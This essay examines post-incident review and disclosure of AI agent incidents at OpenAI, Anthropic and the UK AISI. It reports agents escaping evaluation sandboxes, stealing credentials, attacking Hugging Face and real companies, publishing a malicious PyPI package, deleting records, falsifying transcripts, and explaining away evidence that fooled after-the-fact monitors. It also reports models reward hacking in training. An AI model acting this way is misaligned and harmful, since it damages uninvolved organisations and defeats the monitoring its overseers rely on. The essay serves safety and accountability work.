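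Whether the page would have been useful depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose it checks 20,000 harmless runs over three days and wrongly pages staff about one in 1,000 of them. Those 20 false pages would take ten hours to review at 30 minutes each. At one in 100, there would be 200 false pages and 100 hours of work, more than one person could do in that time, even without sleeping. A single real warning among 200 false ones could easily get the same response as the alert on June 27. OpenAI needs to publish the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs, including other cyber evaluations, where legitimate work looks most like an attack.

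The replay should also use incidents that played no part in building the monitor, since OpenAI improved its searches after studying this one. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. This gives some reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the claim about July, because the July agents reasoned openly and showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. A model that tried to avoid the monitor would be harder to detect.

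If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing runs had applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33. Agents began reading stored secrets at 14:43, and responders started stopping runs at 17:37. The rule could therefore have prevented that theft, but only if responders had known which runs to pause. They linked the alert to ExploitGym later, which suggests that quickly tracing an alert to its run matters as much as the time limit.

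### Corrective actions that someone can check

A corrective action is verifiable if it has an owner, a due date, a test and evidence of completion. The owner should be one person with the authority and budget to do the work. The test should measure the result the laboratory wants, and someone other than the owner should run it.

OpenAI's early July repair shows why it matters how a repair is tested. It fixed the flaw the company had found, but it was meant to keep agents off the internet and away from each other, and it failed at both within days. A better test would have let capable agents look for any route to the internet or to each other before the evaluation resumed.

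The plan in OpenAI's August report is detailed about security, monitoring, training and incident response, but it doesn't include named owners or due dates. Several items under "Changes made" are things that OpenAI "is developing" or "is narrowing", so an outsider can't tell from the report which changes are finished. The company may well track all this internally, and its Safety Advisory Group and a board-level committee oversee the work.

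The examples below turn three of the plan's aims into actions that someone could verify. The owners and dates are invented.

| Aim | Owner and date | Test | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs stop if nobody answers a page | Head of evaluation infrastructure, November 30 | Send a drill alert at night and have on-call staff ignore it | Log of when each run ended, and a count of any still active |
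| Reports of contact between agents reach response leaders | Head of incident response, November 15 | Plant a harmless note in a test run where staff will see it | The resulting report, with the time each person received it |
| Models stop attacking their environment when stuck | Head of post-training, before the next large training run | Give the model 3,000 broken tasks that it never saw in training | Number of attempted escapes, with transcripts and the exact model version |

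A developer can lower the count in the third test by teaching the model to hide its reasoning, so the test should count actions. OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds that determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during training or waits until the next run. OpenAI should write down the threshold numbers before training begins, because moving a threshold is tempting once a promising and expensive model has crossed it.

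After the laboratory closes a corrective action, later changes can reopen the gap. The laboratory should therefore repeat important tests on a schedule and reopen the action if a test fails.

### The case for blame-free review

A blame-free review lets staff describe their mistakes without being punished for honest errors. It identifies people by role and asks why a decision made sense to them. On June 27, the most useful witness was whoever advised that the run could continue. If that person expects to lose their job, they have good reason to say little, and the laboratory may never learn whether the cause was a vague rule, repeated false alarms or pressure to finish the evaluation.

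The roles recorded in an incident review have to include seniority. LeadDev describes an outage in which responders spent three hours looking in the wrong place because the team with the most senior person on the call had deflected attention to the network team. Nobody wanted to challenge a director at 3 am. A review that recorded only "the responders investigated the network" would have missed the cause of the delay.

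People outside the laboratory suffered the damage. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the experiment, and it can fairly ask why nobody should answer for the July 7 restart. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its test environments, and the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports a separate Senate inquiry. In Common Dreams, two experts say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. METR, an outside investigator, acknowledges that its wish not to discourage future cooperation affected some judgment calls in drafting, although it stands by its conclusions.

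This is a good argument for outside accountability, but a weak one for punishing the on-call engineer. A laboratory can protect honest mistakes and still discipline people who destroy evidence or knowingly break a rule. It can also hold executives responsible for their own decisions, such as how many people watch evaluations at night and whether corrective actions finish on time. The board or an outside body should judge those decisions, since executives can't credibly clear themselves.

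Before interviewing staff, a laboratory should tell them that it can't fully protect their statements, because a court or Congress could demand them. It should also base as much of the timeline as possible on logs and messages from the time of the incident, so that the review depends less on what people are willing to say afterwards.

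## Sharing reports with investigators, other labs and the public

A candid internal review contains staff names, working exploits and details of unreleased models, so a lab can rarely send it to outsiders unchanged. The lab usually needs several versions, and the people preparing them should work from one master record. Otherwise, a date corrected in the regulator's version may stay wrong in the public one.

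| Recipient | What it needs | What the laboratory can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Times, accounts and addresses involved, credentials taken, data changed or deleted, and a contact who can answer questions | Details of the model and of unrelated runs |
| Software vendor | The product version, its configuration and enough evidence to reproduce the flaw | Names of affected parties, and most of the agents' reasoning |
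| Evaluation contractor | The prompts, the environment's settings and the records of the affected runs | Results from other evaluations |
| Independent investigator | Complete records, interviews with staff and, where possible, access to the model | Live credentials and irrelevant personal data |
| Other laboratories | The conditions that led to the incident, the warnings staff missed, and checks to run | Names of affected parties, and working exploits |
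| Regulator | Whatever the law lists, and a contact | Depends on the law |
| Public | What happened, who suffered harm, how sure the laboratory is of the causes, and what it has withheld | Exploits, personal data and some details of training |

The affected party should be told first, because it may still be able to limit the damage. Anthropic began searching its cyber evaluations for incidents on Thursday, July 23, and had found three by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on Monday, July 27, and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was right to contact them before it told the public, but Claude had taken credentials from at least two of the three. A short warning on Friday, with details to follow, would have been better because the owners could have used the weekend to replace those credentials.

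### Matching details between Hugging Face and OpenAI

An affected company and a laboratory can each hold half of the evidence without knowing it. In July, Hugging Face could see which accounts the intruder used on its systems, while OpenAI could see what its agents had sent out and stored. When OpenAI asked about the breach on July 17, neither company connected the two sets of evidence. They made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI came back with specific credentials and the two companies' findings matched.

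An access token is a long random string, so two companies that find the same one are very probably looking at related events. A shared network address is weaker evidence if it belongs to a cloud provider with many customers. The July agents also sent requests through an application at Modal and through public web services, so some of the addresses in Hugging Face's logs would have belonged to intermediaries.

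Companies can compare tokens without revealing them by sharing a fingerprint of each one. Once Hugging Face had identified the stolen tokens, it could have sent their fingerprints to the few laboratories able to run such agents. Each laboratory could have computed the fingerprints of any tokens in its own agents' transcripts and looked for matches. OpenAI's agents had posted tokens to their message board on July 10, so a search on July 17 would probably have found them, two days before agents read hundreds of OpenAI's own stored secrets. Someone would still have had to check each match, because the agents had found the tokens in a public dataset that another laboratory might have downloaded for ordinary reasons.

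### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

Matching credentials can show whose agents were responsible, but investigators need much wider access to explain what the agents did. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on July 29. OpenAI set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Everything else was out of scope, including the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

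METR's investigators originally planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six. Their first report to the company raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6. Their second report noted that the data were incomplete, so they returned on August 15 and 16 to work with a larger set.

The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. Their analysis also depended on how fast OpenAI let them run its models. The limit was 40 million tokens per minute at first, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, one complete reading would have taken about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. When investigators have only two days on site, as these did, the rate limit largely determines how many hypotheses they can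 test.

METR took no payment, as is its policy, but it accepted the free model credits it needed for the analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained over 100. METR paraphrased other excerpts and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also withheld some figures on the number of runs and their budgets, and some context on how it had trained and used the prototype. It had part of one agent's name replaced with "[big]". In each case METR gives intellectual property as the reason.

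OpenAI also commented on the draft beyond its redactions, and METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such comments matter because a company can use them to make a report much less critical without removing any facts.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics have argued that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation can choose the dates, remove text and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They also object that six days was far too short, and that the team could not test the model behind most of the attack.

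METR's defence is partly that OpenAI brought the investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and supplied more data when they found gaps. METR believes this sets a strong precedent. It stands by its findings, though its wish to keep companies cooperating influenced some drafting decisions.

The published document also has a safeguard against hidden cuts. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording for each redaction, and according to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text explicitly notes it. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut without acknowledging it, METR could have used that statement to warn readers.

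The redactions probably did less damage than the limits on the investigation's scope. Readers can see where most of the redacted material was, and METR still published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, such as the agents' extensive efforts to falsify transcripts. But a limit on scope removes whole questions, and the investigators cannot judge how important the answers would have been. The limits here excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the days when agents broke into the company's own systems.

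METR's dependence on future access is a bigger concern than the free credits, because an investigator who needs an invitation for the next case has a reason to be tactful even if it isn't paid. Laboratories could reduce this problem by agreeing on terms before an incident. Those terms could let investigators examine relevant events outside the original dates, limit redactions to a few named categories and require the company to state how many it made in each.

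A public body would depend less on invitations. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government, reports that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have no regulatory role, which might make companies more willing to talk to it.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

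Anthropic announced on September 9 that METR would investigate its incidents under wider terms. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, which would end on November 4 if counted from the announcement, and both sides can agree to extend it.

METR published a report on Anthropic the next day, but it does not give METR's findings on the incidents. The report came from a separate, 11-week study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

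The prospect of an outside check can improve a company's own review before the outsiders begin. While collecting transcripts for METR's incident investigation in August, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that their July search had overlooked. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million.

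### What happened at Anthropic

All four Anthropic incidents occurred in exercises built by the same evaluation contractor, which Anthropic identified in July as Irregular. In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look and stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

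The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The other incidents date from April onwards. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company in four runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's September account, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

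Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In another incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

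It is hard for outsiders to judge how much responsibility Anthropic and Irregular each bear for the open connection. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding between them and says that neither knew about the misconfiguration until July. Both could have tested the connection, watched the runs live or read more of the logs afterwards. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good approach to repairs, but a review should still record who configured the network, who was supposed to check it and what each side had told the other. Other laboratories need those details to know which part of their own contractor arrangements to inspect.

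### Did the laboratories share one fault?

The similarity between these incidents and those at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is easy to overstate.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | No direct access, but agents exploited a shared service | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Relevant instruction | Use only the specified vulnerability | "You have no internet access", in effect | No specific limits on internet use |
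| Who ran the environment | OpenAI | A contractor built it for Anthropic's evaluations | AISI |
| Contact between agents | Extensive | None found | Later agents reused what one had left online |
| How the incident came to light | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it | Anthropic searched stored transcripts | An alert during testing |

A simple test for a direct internet connection would have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration. OpenAI's environment would have passed the test, and AISI would have learned only that its chosen settings were working. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari adds a case involving Meta's Muse Spark model to the list of incidents that exposed weak testing environments and access controls. That description could cover either an attacked service or a connection left open by accident.

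The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was similarly cautious about the first two disclosures. It thought that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

The incidents share a likely contributing factor, which is that many of the agents had no permitted way to make progress. Some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, Claude could not reach some of its fictional targets, and some of AISI's prompts were faulty. This doesn't explain every run, but it is a more useful lesson to share than "secure your sandbox" because staff can check before a run whether a task has a permitted solution.

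### Which lessons could have travelled sooner

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to begin its search on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and by July 24 had found three incidents, evidence of which had been in its transcripts for months.

By late May, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet during runs that should not have had access. A short message to other laboratories might have been enough to bring some of this to light earlier: "Test your offline environments from the inside, and search old transcripts for outside connections." If Anthropic had acted on it as quickly as it acted in July, it would probably have found its April incidents in early June and closed the connection before any later runs used it. The January incident might still have gone unnoticed, because the July search missed it.

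This counterfactual is fairly generous. OpenAI's leaders had not grasped the importance of what some of their staff had seen, so they could hardly have explained it to competitors. A vague warning in May would also have had less force than the July news that agents had broken into another company.

Anthropic also had findings that could have helped OpenAI. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both actions on August 31. That spring, OpenAI was training the prototype in environments where some agents earned rewards by cheating. OpenAI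 already tried to repair faulty tasks, but seeing Anthropic's figure earlier might have persuaded it to look harder.

Anthropic later tested how much such defects matter by training a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports OpenAI's view that training contributed to the July attack, although the two companies' models and methods differ. Anthropic could design the simulations because OpenAI had published details of the attack.

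### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

Because of the incidents, Anthropic also wrote down what it expects of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, these tests should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. These organisations should let the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, and they should confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. A monitor with a description of the permitted scope should alert a human and end the run if the agent goes beyond that scope.

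The prompt should also replace claims with instructions. For example, "You do not have internet access" should become "You should not access the internet". The instruction remains valid whatever the network settings are, but the claim becomes false if the network is misconfigured, which may give the agent a reason to treat real websites as simulated. Any laboratory can make this change in a few minutes, and it would have been worth sharing by itself.

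The published practices mainly aim to prevent incidents. They don't set a deadline for contractors to report an incident or a period for keeping logs. Anthropic's contracts may cover both, but other laboratories that copy the practices should add these requirements.

### When the first explanation changes

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It explained that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

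Its experiments support the change. Investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model more often acknowledged possible harm but acted in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate test, they showed individual results from the run to other copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

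The revised explanation matters to other laboratories because it calls for additional fixes. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these four incidents, but the model would still tend to explain away evidence. This tendency can also affect monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behavior.

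A first disclosure should separate what the agent did from why the laboratory thinks it did it. The laboratory can release the facts within days, but it should date its explanation and state how confident it is. Corrections also have to reach the people who relied on the earlier version. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated database entry dated September 1, places the incidents between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed an incident from January and revised its explanation. The entry also mentions a "temporary halt in AI training", though Anthropic had paused only its higher-risk training environments.

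Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23 alongside a separate AISI report on the same Mythos 5 runs. According to Kumari, Anthropic restarted the most serious run from a particular point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack on a GitHub project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued after the researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The two reports are more convincing together than either would be alone, because organisations with different interests examined the same incident and both found a problem with the model.

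### Manifold Security's count of missing details

Other disclosures contain much less. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger kept by Manifold Security, an AI security company. As of October 30, it listed 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Only 12% of the disclosures (about seven) gave the exact model and version, and 24% (about 14) fully explained the root cause. Manifold also found that 92% of the "core details" of the agents' setup, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were not fully public.

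The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, which one executive told IT Brew "might as well be two years". That figure includes both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it takes to publish. Anthropic disclosed its April incidents at least 91 days after they happened but within a week of finding them. Its January incident became public more than seven months after it happened but less than six weeks after its discovery. These companies mainly needed to detect incidents sooner, since publishing faster would have saved relatively little time.

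The length of the delay before disclosure depends on which event counts as the start. OpenAI's first disclosure came 10 days after agents broke into Hugging Face, but 92 days after the agents wrote their first unexpected file to the package service. A ledger should therefore give separate dates for the start, the discovery, the notice to affected parties and the public disclosure.

Manifold's figures cover only public reports of harmful actions, so they leave out incidents that companies never disclosed and most near misses. Long delays are probably underrepresented, because an incident from August 2026 that becomes public in 2027 is not yet in the data. IT Brew's article does not explain how Manifold searched for incidents or decided that a cause was "fully" disclosed. Manifold also has a commercial interest in the subject, since companies that worry about uncontrolled agents are its potential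 customers.

Even OpenAI's unusually detailed report leaves out the run budgets and the model used in its harness experiment. This doesn't make the main finding implausible, but the percentages are best read as one company's assessment of the incidents it found and can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

### What the law requires in a report

Legal duties fill only some of these gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025, requires very little detail. A developer must give the date of a "critical safety incident", the reasons it qualifies and a short description in plain language, and must say whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority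 within 24 hours.

The question about internal use is welcome because it shows that legislators had research settings in mind, but most kinds of qualifying incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless an evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's July agents did try to deceive what they thought was a scorer, and that exclusion may not apply to them because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. A lawyer could still argue that their behavior fell short of the required level of risk.

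New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. A developer that has to report in both states would be wise to prepare for that deadline and add to its report as the investigation progresses.

The European Union expects much more in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a report on a serious incident should give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. It should also include a root-cause analysis and any related patterns, which can include near misses. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

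That list is close to what a good post-incident review contains, although it is unclear how far the rules apply to a prototype that a company never intended to sell. A laboratory that collects the information the EU asks for after every serious incident will have almost everything California asks for. It still should not use the legal form as its review, because an engineer who has to prevent the next incident needs more detail about settings and permissions than a regulator does.

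### Common formats and contracts

Incidents are hard to compare if every laboratory describes them in its own way. Participants at a workshop held in May by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part. NIST published the findings in November.

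Workshop participants found that ordinary security monitoring can miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent, and that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services. Both problems arose in the July attack, two months after the workshop. Participants wanted better records of agents' reasoning and of the accounts and credentials that agents use. They also noted that an incident is hard to reproduce when a model may respond differently each time.

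Workshop participants also recommended contract clauses on incident notification, audit rights and the preservation of evidence, because the records that investigators need after an incident may belong to a model developer, cloud provider or other vendor. Such clauses would suit contracts between a laboratory and its evaluation contractors, where one company may control the model's transcripts and the other the network logs.

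NIST plans to update its general incident response guide to cover AI, including harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. It also plans to set up a community for people who manage AI incidents and a task group on monitoring and containing agents. Until a standard exists, laboratories could agree to report the exact model, the harness version, the intended and actual network access, the safeguards in use and the time of each discovery, which is more than most disclosures in Manifold's ledger contain.

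One security executive told IT Brew that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system could serve as a reference point. CVE gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, so engineers at different companies know they mean the same one. Identifiers could help with AI incidents too, since news reports already mix up the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. But a CVE entry describes a flaw in a product, which a vendor can usually patch. An agent incident may come from a combination of a faulty task, a model's tendencies and a shared service, so its entry would need room for several causes.

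### Confidential channels

Laboratories can share an incident with each other without making it public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Labs could use a channel like this to warn each other before the facts are ready to publish. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot see what the companies share or whether anyone acts on it.

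An independent organisation can also collect information from competing developers and publish any patterns it finds. METR did this in May with its Frontier Risk Report, which drew on extensive non-public information from four developers, according to The Decoder. All four therefore had evidence before July that sandbox escapes had happened at more than one laboratory. However, periodic reports are too slow for urgent warnings.

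Aviation offers a model for sharing reports of near misses. In the United States, pilots, controllers and other staff can report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, and removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally does not penalize someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within 10 days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

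AI would benefit from separating the organisation that receives reports from the one that punishes violations. An engineer who noticed the message board in May could have described it to a neutral body without accusing a colleague. That body could then have asked other laboratories whether they had seen anything similar.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most capable models. A report about a highly persistent prototype in tens of thousands of parallel runs could have come from very few of them. Legal protection for the person who reports would therefore matter more than removing the company's name. A confidential reporting system should never replace notifying an affected party, which wouldn't know from an anonymous bulletin that it needed to change its passwords.

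### What to withhold, and how

Security is the strongest reason to withhold details, but the risk is often temporary. A laboratory can set a date to reconsider such a redaction, such as the expected release date of a patch.

Privacy is a good reason to keep affected organisations' names out of a public report unless they agree, and it can limit the release of transcripts. Anthropic initially planned to publish only the transcript of the PyPI incident, lightly redacted, because the others could expose the organisations that Claude had attacked. It has since released that transcript so that other researchers can build on its analysis. A complete transcript is often more useful than short quotations from many runs, because researchers can check the company's interpretation against the rest of the run.

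Trade secrets are harder to weigh, since outsiders can't judge the value of information they haven't seen. In METR's report, OpenAI allowed only the phrase "at least tens of thousands" for the number of agents. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 6% of 20,000 but just over 1% of 90,000. Readers need a rough rate to estimate how many of their own runs might behave this way. A range such as "between 20,000 and 30,000" would let them calculate that rate and probably reveal little about how OpenAI trains its models.

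Anthropic faced the same question over METR's November study of its development speed. Co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes his argument that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That argument is serious for methods that speed up research, but much weaker for an incident report, where the most useful details concern network access, credentials and alerts. It could apply to an account of how training produced the behavior, which a lab might share with investigators and summarize for everyone else.

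The same study shows how readers can get some protection against a misleading summary. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating. After an incident, a laboratory could similarly ask its investigators to compare the public report with the full review and say whether the omissions change the overall impression, without revealing the omitted material.

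Liability is the reason for withholding information that a company is least likely to give openly. A detailed admission can help someone who sues the company, and a dispute with a contractor can make both sides reluctant to write down who was supposed to check what. Lawyers should review a public report, but they should not decide alone what affected parties and other laboratories receive. The company can release the chronology and technical conditions first and address legal responsibility in a separate document. If it withholds something because of possible litigation, it should say so, or readers may mistake the omission for a security precaution.
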